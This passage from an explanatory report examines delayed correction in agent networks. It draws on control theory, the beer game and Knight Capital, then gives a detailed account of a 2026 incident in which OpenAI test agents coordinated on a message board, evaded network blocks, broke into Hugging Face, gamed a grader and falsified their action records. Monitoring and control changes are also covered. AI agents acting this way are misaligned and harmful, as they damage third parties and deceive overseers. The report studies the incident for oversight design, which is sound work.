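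Newer models catch more errors in some tests. When Singh and Pawar asked several models to check figures straight after the first step, Llama 3 70B found 51% of the false ones and the much newer Qwen3.5 found 87%. Qwen3.5 caught 98% of the wrong percentages, many of which were plainly implausible, but only 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. Even a very good model cannot recognise a plausible figure as false without the filings.

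### What short experiments can say about delay

None of these experiments measured how the final damage depends on the delay before a correction. The closest is *From Spark to Fire*, which intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step. By then the agents had produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work containing the error, respectively. The paper calls the growing difficulty of reversing a false consensus "consensus inertia". But the count covers only the work done before the intervention, so it would rise with delay even if every correction fully worked. The paper doesn't report whether late corrections failed more often.

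Singh and Pawar moved their check from the early handoffs to the end, also a kind of delay. But the error changed form along the way, and the final check couldn't correct anything. The threshold lag from the previous section, at which an error starts to grow faster than people correct it, therefore remains untested for language-model agents.

The experiments are informative about how agents first respond to an error, but they are weak evidence about teams that run for weeks. Most involve two to four agents, and each run covers a single short task. In a long-running team, files and stored memories can bring back a corrected error, as with the imaginary contact list in the AI Village. But errors also have more time to come to light, as when programs crash or customers complain, and the agents in these experiments got little such feedback. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

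Planted errors also aren't typical errors. For their debates, Becker and colleagues kept only the passages that two other models had confirmed to be misleading. On two of the three kinds of question, these passages lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the other passages did. Singh and Pawar changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. They note that errors below 5% may be more common in some fields, and that their checks would probably miss more of these smaller errors.

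An operator who wants to use these results also needs to know how often agents introduce errors. Suppose that 60.7% of false figures reach the final report, as in Singh and Pawar's chain without checks, and that each report contains at most one false figure. If the first agent gets a figure wrong in 1% of reports, about 0.6% of final reports will contain a false figure; if it gets one wrong in 20%, about 12% will. The operator can learn the actual error rate only from records of the team's ordinary work.

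## Why can late correction make an error worse?

When a correction is late, the usual harm is that the error lasts longer. A late correction can also create a new error, because the supervisor is responding to an outdated report. By the time the correction takes effect, the problem may have shrunk, or someone else may have fixed it. Control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, describes how strong a correction can be before delay makes it counterproductive.

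### Acting on old figures

Suppose that a company runs ten servers too many, and that every hour a supervisor tries to remove the whole surplus, using figures that are an hour old. In the first hour the report doesn't show the surplus yet, so nothing changes. The supervisor then sees a surplus of 10 and removes ten servers, which is exactly right. But the next report describes the hour before that removal, so the supervisor removes ten more and leaves the company ten short. The error runs

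10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, ...

and repeats without end, although nothing else has gone wrong. If the figures are two hours old, the swings grow. The company goes from ten servers too many to 20 too few, then 40 too many, then 70 too few.

Halving each correction makes the error settle in both cases. With figures an hour old, the error runs 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25, 0 and soon almost disappears. With figures two hours old, it swings to −7.5, then to about 5.6, and dies away slowly. Longer delays need weaker corrections still. For the error to settle, the supervisor must remove less than about 62% of the reported error each hour if the figures are two hours old, and less than about 45% if they are three hours old, so halving would not be enough at a three-hour delay.

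A supervisor who adjusts continuously faces a similar limit. Let *k* be the strength of the correction. If *k* is 1 per hour and the report shows a surplus of ten, the supervisor removes servers at a rate of ten an hour. When the report is *L* hours old, the error settles only if

*kL* < π/2 ≈ 1.57.

If *k* is 1 per hour, the 95-minute lag in the example of the fifty agents makes *kL* 1.58, so the swings would slowly grow. To avoid any overshoot, the supervisor would have to keep *kL* below about 0.37, which at this lag means correcting less than a quarter as strongly.

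The number π/2 comes from the timing of the swings. At the limit, a full swing takes four times as long as the delay, so every report arrives a quarter of a swing late. The supervisor sees the surplus at its peak just as the real surplus reaches zero, so it makes its largest cut when none is needed.

Facts can also be corrected twice. Suppose an agent needs prices in dollars for a report but finds them in euros, so it multiplies them all by 1.1. An hour later, a supervisor responding to the original complaint converts the price list itself. The agent multiplies the new prices by 1.1 again, so an item that costs €100 appears as $121 instead of the $110 that either fix alone would have produced.

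### Agents that correct one another

Agents can also overcorrect without a supervisor if they keep adjusting to each other. Suppose that several agents each estimate next month's sales. Every agent adds up the differences between its neighbours' estimates and its own, and changes its estimate at that rate per hour. Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, proved a limit for connected networks with two-way links. The agents settle on the average of their starting estimates only if the delay is below

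π ÷ (2*λ*),

where *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the network's graph Laplacian. This is a table like the adjacency matrix in the contagion models, but it has each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever a link joins two agents.

The eigenvalue measures how quickly the network corrects the pattern of disagreement that it corrects fastest. In a ring of ten agents, that pattern puts neighbours on opposite sides of the average. An agent that is 1 too high has two neighbours that are 1 too low. It differs from each by 2, so it moves back at a rate of 4. In an all-to-all network of ten, an agent that is 1 above the average moves back at a rate of 10. The eigenvalue therefore corresponds to *k* in the supervisor's rule.

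| Network of ten agents | Links | Largest Laplacian eigenvalue | Delay at the limit (hours) | Time to halve the slowest disagreement without delay (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10 | 4 | 0.393 | 1.8 |
| Star | 9 | 10 | 0.157 | 0.7 |
| All-to-all | 45 | 10 | 0.157 | 0.07 |

When messages arrive without delay, the all-to-all network agrees much faster than the ring, but it tolerates a delay of only about 9 minutes, compared with 24 for the ring. More links can thus make a network less tolerant of delay. They aren't the only cause. The star has the fewest links of the three but tolerates no more delay than the all-to-all network, because its coordinator responds to nine differences at once. For this reason, Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, warn against building networks around a few highly connected members. They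 also describe a vehicle formation that becomes unstable when one vehicle starts using its position relative to one additional vehicle. The extra information is correct, but using it changes how strongly the formation reacts.

These limits apply when each agent adds up the differences between its own estimate and its neighbours' estimates. If agents instead move towards the average of their neighbours' estimates, an agent with nine neighbours reacts no more strongly than an agent with two. The limit then rises to 0.79 hours for the ring and the star and to 1.41 hours for the all-to-all network, which can tolerate the longest delay of the three.

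*The Most Exigent Eigenvalue* (2015) points out that almost all research on delayed consensus assumes an agent's information about itself is as out of date as its information about its neighbours. This assumption fits AI agents less well, because an AI agent usually knows its own current estimate. If it moves from there towards its neighbours' old estimates, it can't leave the range of recent estimates, so the swings can't grow, although the group may miss the true average. The limits are more relevant when a coordinator compares everyone's reports after the same delay and then sends out adjustments.

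### The beer game

People often overcorrect when their actions take time to have an effect. The best-known demonstration is the beer game, a board game from MIT in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week the first three order beer from the next player up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. Storing a case costs $0.50 a week, and failing to supply one costs $1. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. The players are not allowed to discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

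*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; journal version 1989) analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. In the game, customers order four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week from then on. Demand changed only that once, but orders and stocks rose and fell in cycles of about 21 weeks. Orders to the factory's brewery peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, so a 4-case increase at the shop became a 28-case increase at the brewery. Supply-chain researchers call this growth the bullwhip effect.

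The teams' costs were on average ten times those of a simple ordering rule. The comparison is a little unfair, since Sterman chose the rule's settings by simulating the same game, but the rule used only information that the players had. It sets each week's order at

expected demand + *α* × (target − stock − *β* × orders on the way),

where *α* is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to fix at once and *β* is the share of the orders on the way that the player counts. Sterman fitted the rule to each player's decisions and found an average *β* of 0.34. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the beer already on its way.

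If a retailer with *α* = 1 is 12 cases short and already has 12 on the way, it only needs to order enough to meet normal demand. But if it counts only 34% of the cases on the way, it orders about eight more than it needs, and may do so again the next week. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't arrived.

The best settings in Sterman's simulations were 1 for both *α* and *β*, which means that a player tries to fix the whole shortage at once (*α*) and counts every order still on the way (*β*). Counting those orders lets the player correct this strongly without causing swings. In this game, strong corrections are dangerous mainly when a player forgets the earlier ones.

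Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused. Better knowledge of demand doesn't solve the problem. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player the range of likely demand, and the bullwhip effect remained. Practice may help more, since Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly over repeated games. But a supervisor who handles a serious incident once a year gets little practice.

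### Language-model agents in the same supply chain

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language-model agents. They ran each model 30 times, for 25 weeks per run, with the same customer demand every time.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
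|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without any special training, GPT-5 mini reduced costs by 33% and Qwen-3 4B by 77% compared with teams drawn from more than 100 students. These percentages are approximate because they imply somewhat different costs for the students. But a company that used GPT-5 mini could pay more than twice the average cost in an unlucky run.

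The agents' orders varied more from run to run at each step up the chain and as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". It appeared even without an outside shock, when customers ordered four cases every week. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) suggests that the bullwhip effect results from friction between players who think ahead to different degrees. Such a mixture may make the effect worse, but Long and colleagues found swings in orders even when all four agents in a chain used the same model.

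Asking the model for 10 or even 100 answers and taking the most common one did not make the orders steadier. Long and colleagues attribute the failure to systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting beer already on the way. Sterman's players made much the same mistakes.

A spending limit on each agent worked better, reducing costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which needed it less. The limit capped the size of corrections by preventing an agent that had run out of beer from placing an enormous order.

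Extra information had mixed effects. Telling every agent the current customer demand reduced costs by 7% to 25% for the same three models. But the more advanced models did worse when they also received five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility. Sharing data on stock levels and incoming beer helped little and often increased the swings. So giving an agent a list of corrections under way may not be enough, because the agent also has to use the list properly.

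The extra training taught Qwen-3 4B to do this better. After each simulated game, the researchers judged every order by the costs that followed it over the rest of the game, so an order that caused a surplus ten weeks later counted against the model. The average cost fell by 40%. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because they trained the model on randomly generated demand and tested it on the standard pattern. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, and newer ones may be steadier. Inventory is also easier to score than most of the work companies give agents.

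### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software fault that its staff made worse while trying to repair it. The main account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

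Knight was preparing to join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, ran on eight servers. In late July a technician copied new code to seven of them but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had never retested the function.

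From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff at Knight noticed when the market opened that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. The monitoring tool didn't display the limit, and heavy volume made its reports late and inaccurate. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading.

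In one attempted repair, Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders then triggered the old Power Peg code on those servers too. If the eight servers shared orders equally, the repair could have exposed eight times as many new orders to the fault. The SEC found that the repair worsened the problem but didn't estimate how much of the loss it caused.

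This harm came from a wrong diagnosis, unlike the swings in the beer game. The fault was in the server that had missed the most recent change, so removing that change was the wrong correction, though it is often a sensible first response to a fault. A smaller correction in the same direction would have done less damage, but it would still have been wrong.

### Correcting safely after a delay

A supervisor can reduce the risk of overshooting by tracking corrections already under way. In the first server example, the supervisor could subtract the ten servers removed since the latest report, see that no surplus remained, and stop. The error would run 10, 10, 0, 0 and stay at 0. In a network where several people and agents can make corrections, this requires a shared record of what each one has changed, when the change should take effect, and how large the effect should be.

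The method depends on the supervisor knowing that effect. If every order removed or added twice as many servers as intended, the same careful supervisor would alternate indefinitely between having ten servers too many and ten too few. Smaller corrections are safer when the supervisor doesn't know how strongly agents will react or whether somebody else has already stepped in. But they leave part of the error in place longer, so they suit errors that do little harm each hour.

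Before changing a whole network, a supervisor should test the diagnosis on a small part of it. With fifty agents, the supervisor could write down what should improve, then give one agent the new instructions. The supervisor must then wait for a report that reflects the change, since an earlier one would show only the old behaviour. If Knight's staff had removed the new code from one working server first, they might have seen the fault appear there and left the other six alone.

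But Knight lost an average of about $10 million for every minute of faulty trading, far too much to allow time for a careful test. An immediate halt is better when harm builds up quickly or nobody can reverse it, provided that the system can safely stand still. It doesn't require a correct diagnosis. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is genuine, *h* the harm per minute, *t* the number of minutes needed to find and fix the fault, and *c* the cost of halting, the supervisor should halt when

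*p* × *h* × *t* > *c*.

Suppose a fault costs $1,000 a minute and takes an hour to fix, and a halt costs $20,000 in lost work. Halting is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a one-in-three chance of being genuine. At Knight's rate of loss, halting would have been worthwhile on much weaker evidence, perhaps even the early e-mails.

Some systems have to keep running, so halting them is itself a very large correction. In the beer game, a wholesaler who stopped ordering until the cause of a surplus was clear would probably run out of beer a few weeks later, then order too much to compensate.

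## What happened when some 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated before anyone intervened?

Knight's senior staff noticed a problem as soon as the market opened, but in July 2026 OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, each on its own test. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

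Much of what is publicly known comes from two investigations, one by OpenAI and one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. All times below are in UTC.

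### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI's agents could install software through Artifactory, a store of software packages on the company's own servers. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, so Artifactory became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet, although OpenAI had tried to block their access. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of this internet access.

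In June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a program through a specified weakness. Agents taking the test gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and a security tool raised an alarm the next day. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

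The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, staff found an unauthorised user account and other evidence of a takeover. They took Artifactory offline, removed the agents' shared login details, blocked the weakness they knew about and set up a new copy. This also happened to clear the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

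OpenAI then started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the first runs in METR's records began. By 16:01, agents were exchanging messages again. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, which started the main message board.

On 9 July, agents broke into a computing environment that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and later used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online and posted them to the board. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face server to return internal data, including more login details. At 16:07, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and within 13 hours agents had administrator access to several groups of servers. By the end, they had run code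 in 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended them but doesn't know why. The remaining agents still had working login details and continued the attack, downloading Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access later that day.

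Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. The company blamed an autonomous system of AI agents, which it had detected and analysed largely with its own AI. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of about 163 an hour. These figures include only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

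OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Unusual activity involving Artifactory set off an alarm at 12:03 that day, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

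The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking the victim to cancel login details that the victim had already cancelled. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

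### How long each part of the response took

The table divides OpenAI's response to three events into the four parts of oversight lag.

| Part of the lag | Message board, started 12 May | Takeover of Artifactory, 26 June | Attack on Hugging Face, 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | About 2 weeks | About a day | 8 days 7 hours |
| Understanding and reporting | Leaders of the July response didn't know about the board | Staff traced it to ExploitGym; time not published | 5 hours 34 minutes, including the decision |
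| Deciding | No published decision to stop | Advice that stopping wasn't required | Included above |
| Taking effect | Repair cleared the board by 6 July | Artifactory offline on 5 July | First runs stopped on 19 July; new runs blocked by 20 July |

OpenAI took far longer to notice the attack on Hugging Face than to respond to it, with about 97% of the time before it began stopping the runs spent unaware of the problem. Even that figure understates the delay, because the alarm on 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network and came six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken even longer to recognise its part in the attack.

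In June, by contrast, OpenAI noticed within about a day. Faster detection would have made little difference, because staff let the test continue. The agents kept their access for about another week, until the server failed under the load.

OpenAI also took longer to carry out its later decision to stop than the table suggests. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work using the research model behind most of the attack or closely related models. It then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after it began stopping the runs.

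### Why the warnings didn't stop the work

Different people at OpenAI saw different parts of the problem. The team in May saw messages and internet access, the staff who investigated in June saw suspicious network activity and the message board, and staff in July saw a broken server and an intruder's account. This fits Singh's argument, described earlier, that each team may have evidence that suggests a different response.

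The scattered evidence only partly explains the delay. The June investigators had already connected the board to ExploitGym, but the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and says that the company is still reviewing its procedures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having both missed warnings and failed to act on them. Better alarms would help with missed warnings, but not necessarily with the failure to act.

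Repairing Artifactory seems to have made it look safe to resume. The repair closed one route that agents had used, but they still had the same reasons to look for another. Some of their tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that the models had solved.

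Training had also made the problem worse. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and that some had received rewards for it. Serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had become more common. A new copy of Artifactory couldn't remove behaviour the model had already learned.

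As with Knight's repair, a small trial might have shown that the diagnosis was wrong. The agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart and exchanging messages within a day. OpenAI could have run a limited number of agents for a day or two and read their reasoning before starting tens of thousands. But a very small trial might have missed the board, because an agent needs others to talk to.

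### How isolated agents formed a network

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off for the test.

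The board was close to an all-to-all network, since any agent could write a message that all the others could find. There are 719,400 possible pairs among 1,200 agents. The board soon became unwieldy, and by the evening of 9 July a list of its top-level messages took up 14 megabytes. One agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent independently had the same idea, and this time others copied it.

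The agents also developed a loose hierarchy. About ten hours after the board began, its founder met an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and gave it a file of notes. The second agent became a coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning that it should build a way to delegate instead of owning everything, and it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators emerged.

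METR sampled 30 runs at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator, often passed on by other agents. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

Stopping the coordinator would therefore have cut off only about a tenth of new assignments, and other agents would have continued the work it had already handed out. The coordinator also wasn't the main organiser of the attack on Hugging Face, and most agents apparently didn't need an order to join that attack. METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the analysis identified an assignment or a division of labour as a motive for only 25 of them.

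### Holds, vetoes and ownership

Agents that share files can easily undo each other's work, so the group adopted some rules. An "owner" was responsible for a piece of work. Any agent could post "HOLD" to ask others to wait, or "VETO" to object to a plan.

The rules sometimes worked well. In one case, a file that several agents needed disappeared, and its owner didn't respond. A second agent had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked for an earlier case to follow, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the second agent for taking over and posted that it would hold off on making changes and only monitor.

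On other occasions the rules gave little protection. One agent posted a risky proposal, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Other agents ignored requests to pause or overwrote files that were on hold. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. METR counted 429 signed messages by 13 July, but at least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

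Even a perfect signature would have proved only which agent sent an instruction, and none of the agents had the right to authorise an attack on another company. In an example from OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued.

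### Why so many agents joined

METR looked closely at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% were already taking part in work related to Hugging Face when an agent obtained the first internal data on 11 July. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. More agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00, about four hours after the discovery, than in any other hour. Some agents may have taken part only briefly.

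Most of the agents hoped to learn how ExploitGym graded their work. Among the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 gave this as a reason, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could give more than one reason, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

The agents may have copied each other in a cascade, but the speed alone doesn't prove it. Nearly all of them were copies of one model with similar goals, so many might have independently made the same decision after reading about the discovery. The agents' written reasoning suggests imitation played some part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

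Other agents also recognised the limit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. The agents' ethical objections rarely changed what they did.

Some agents refused to join. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical", and reports that some agents even took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Others objected only to particular actions. One agent proposed using an email account it had found in the environment rented from Modal to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the board for consent, another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (tricking people into granting access), and the first agent obeyed. Objections could therefore restrain an agent, but few agents objected to the attack as a whole.

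No agent warned a person, as far as METR could find. A search of about 1,300 transcripts turned up only three to six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their job. Others saw no way to contact anyone, although they didn't look for one. Some raised the problem on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

### A false belief about the grader

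Within hours of the main board's creation, the agents had worked out how to generate the "flags", the codes that prove an agent has completed its task. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also check whether they had used the intended weakness, so they tried to defeat that check. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

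The group could correct some of its other mistakes. When one agent predicted the next wave of computer restarts from very little evidence, the restarts didn't come and other agents quickly rejected its theory. The agents couldn't test their belief about the grader in the same way, because the grader ran only after an agent submitted its answer, and submission normally ended the run. As in the experiments on error spread, having many agents helped little when none of them could check a claim against better information.

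Some agents joined experiments that might ruin their own tasks. Coordinators recruited them from agents that had little of their budget left. One reluctant agent eventually agreed after another argued that the results could save hundreds of others. A few experiments revealed small details about the grader, but by 13 July METR had seen no general method of deceiving it succeed.

The false belief also led agents to tamper with the records of their own actions, which they expected the grader to read. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had falsified the record of an action. All were small tests and easy to recognise, but the investigators can't rule out subtler tampering. The tampering seems to have been aimed at the automatic grader, and METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people. A false record can still mislead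 a human reviewer.

### OpenAI's test of monitoring and its planned changes

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its agents, but not that of the agents in this test. It later ran its current monitoring system on records from the incident. OpenAI concludes that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

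Such a warning could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but not necessarily all the harm. Agents broke into the environment rented from Modal about 44 hours before they obtained Hugging Face's internal data, so a warning "more than a day" before they obtained the data might have come after the Modal break-in. OpenAI had also used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so the test was probably easier than a new incident would be. The test doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms, which could lead staff to ignore its warnings.

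The more important change may be that, under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Previously, a test could continue unless someone decided there was enough reason to stop it. A similar rule in June would have favoured a pause, because the staff who investigated had confirmed the activity was real.

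OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. Together, the two targets would allow about an hour between detection and a decision to pause. On 11 July, almost eleven and a half hours passed between the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data and the first command an agent ran there. Even a response several times slower than the targets allow could have interrupted the attack if the monitor had caught the first step.

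Other planned changes include stronger barriers between agents and the internet, tools for stopping every run of a particular test, and clearer rules on who can stop work or approve a restart. OpenAI is also working on ways to end a test automatically if staff don't respond. In training, it plans to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken or impossible and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents without authority. It paused some training of its newest models while it made these changes.

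OpenAI also tested its ordinary safeguards, which are the instructions and software from its public products. In an evaluation based on ExploitGym, they made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems. If agents acted independently, a 100-fold reduction would turn 700 attackers into seven. But on a shared board, one agent's discovery can draw in hundreds of others, so the effect on a whole network could be smaller. It could also be larger if too few agents misbehaved for a board to form.

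### Competing explanations

METR's findings, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra worked on, can be read mainly as a warning about the agents' dispositions. Hundreds of agents recognised a limit and crossed it, and none is known to have asked a person for help. OpenAI instead calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. The conditions were unusual, but the problem wasn't confined to one model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and agents built on a third model later attacked OpenAI's own systems.

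Singh places more responsibility on the organisation, arguing that unexpected behaviour is a reason to decide in advance who must respond and who can stop the work. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the warnings OpenAI missed, and notes that wider questions about standards and governance remain open.

The agents' dispositions help explain why the attack began, while OpenAI's procedures help explain why nobody prevented it after the warnings in May and June. Better-behaved agents might have stopped when faced with an impossible task, even under poor supervision. OpenAI might have prevented the July attack even with the same agents by halting them promptly on 27 June, but only if it had also changed the conditions before restarting.

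The evidence about dispositions has important limits. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for METR's investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on analysis by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description. A reviewing agent suggested that this might be less worrying than it seemed because it had been approved on the message board.

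The records were fairly complete by the end. METR's early conclusions were based on about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the agents' messages about the attack. OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. When METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages, it found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of another six.

OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges considering how its wording might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but stands by its conclusions. After both reports appeared, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't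 disclosed some matters.

METR's investigation also didn't cover whether the same behaviour was common elsewhere or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned changes were adequate. The claim that the new monitoring would have caught the agents in time therefore rests on OpenAI's own test.

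## Who should hold authority in a network of agents?

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face improvised rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto a plan, but no agent had to obey these rules. An operator who deliberately builds a network can decide such matters in advance. Economic models of delegation address whether a principal should hand over a decision. In a network, the operator must also choose which agents may assign, refuse or stop work, and which may overrule others.

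### Four ways to divide authority

The table shows how four structures typically divide these powers. Operators can vary the division, for example by letting a coordinator assign work but not overrule the results. In every structure, the people in charge should also be able to stop everything.

| Structure | Who assigns work | Who can refuse it | Who can stop it | Who can overrule | If a coordinator is out of reach |
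|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinator | The coordinator | A worker, by objecting to the coordinator | The coordinator | The coordinator | Workers finish their tasks, then wait |
| Equal peers | Any agent can ask another | Any agent | Each agent, for its own work | Nobody, so they discuss or vote | Does not apply |
| Layers of coordinators | Each coordinator, within its branch | A worker, by appealing to the next level | Each coordinator, within its branch | The next coordinator up | One branch stalls, or the branches drift apart if the top one is missing |
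| Mixed: a coordinator, with links between workers | The coordinator, though workers can ask each other for help | A worker, by objecting to the coordinator | The coordinator | The coordinator | Workers can keep helping each other but can't settle disputes |

A single coordinator can see the whole job, so it can cancel a task and give it to another agent. It can also mislead every worker at once. The workers may be the first to notice, but a worker's refusal achieves little if the coordinator can pass the task to a more obedient one. Refusals are more useful if they also reach someone who can overrule the coordinator.

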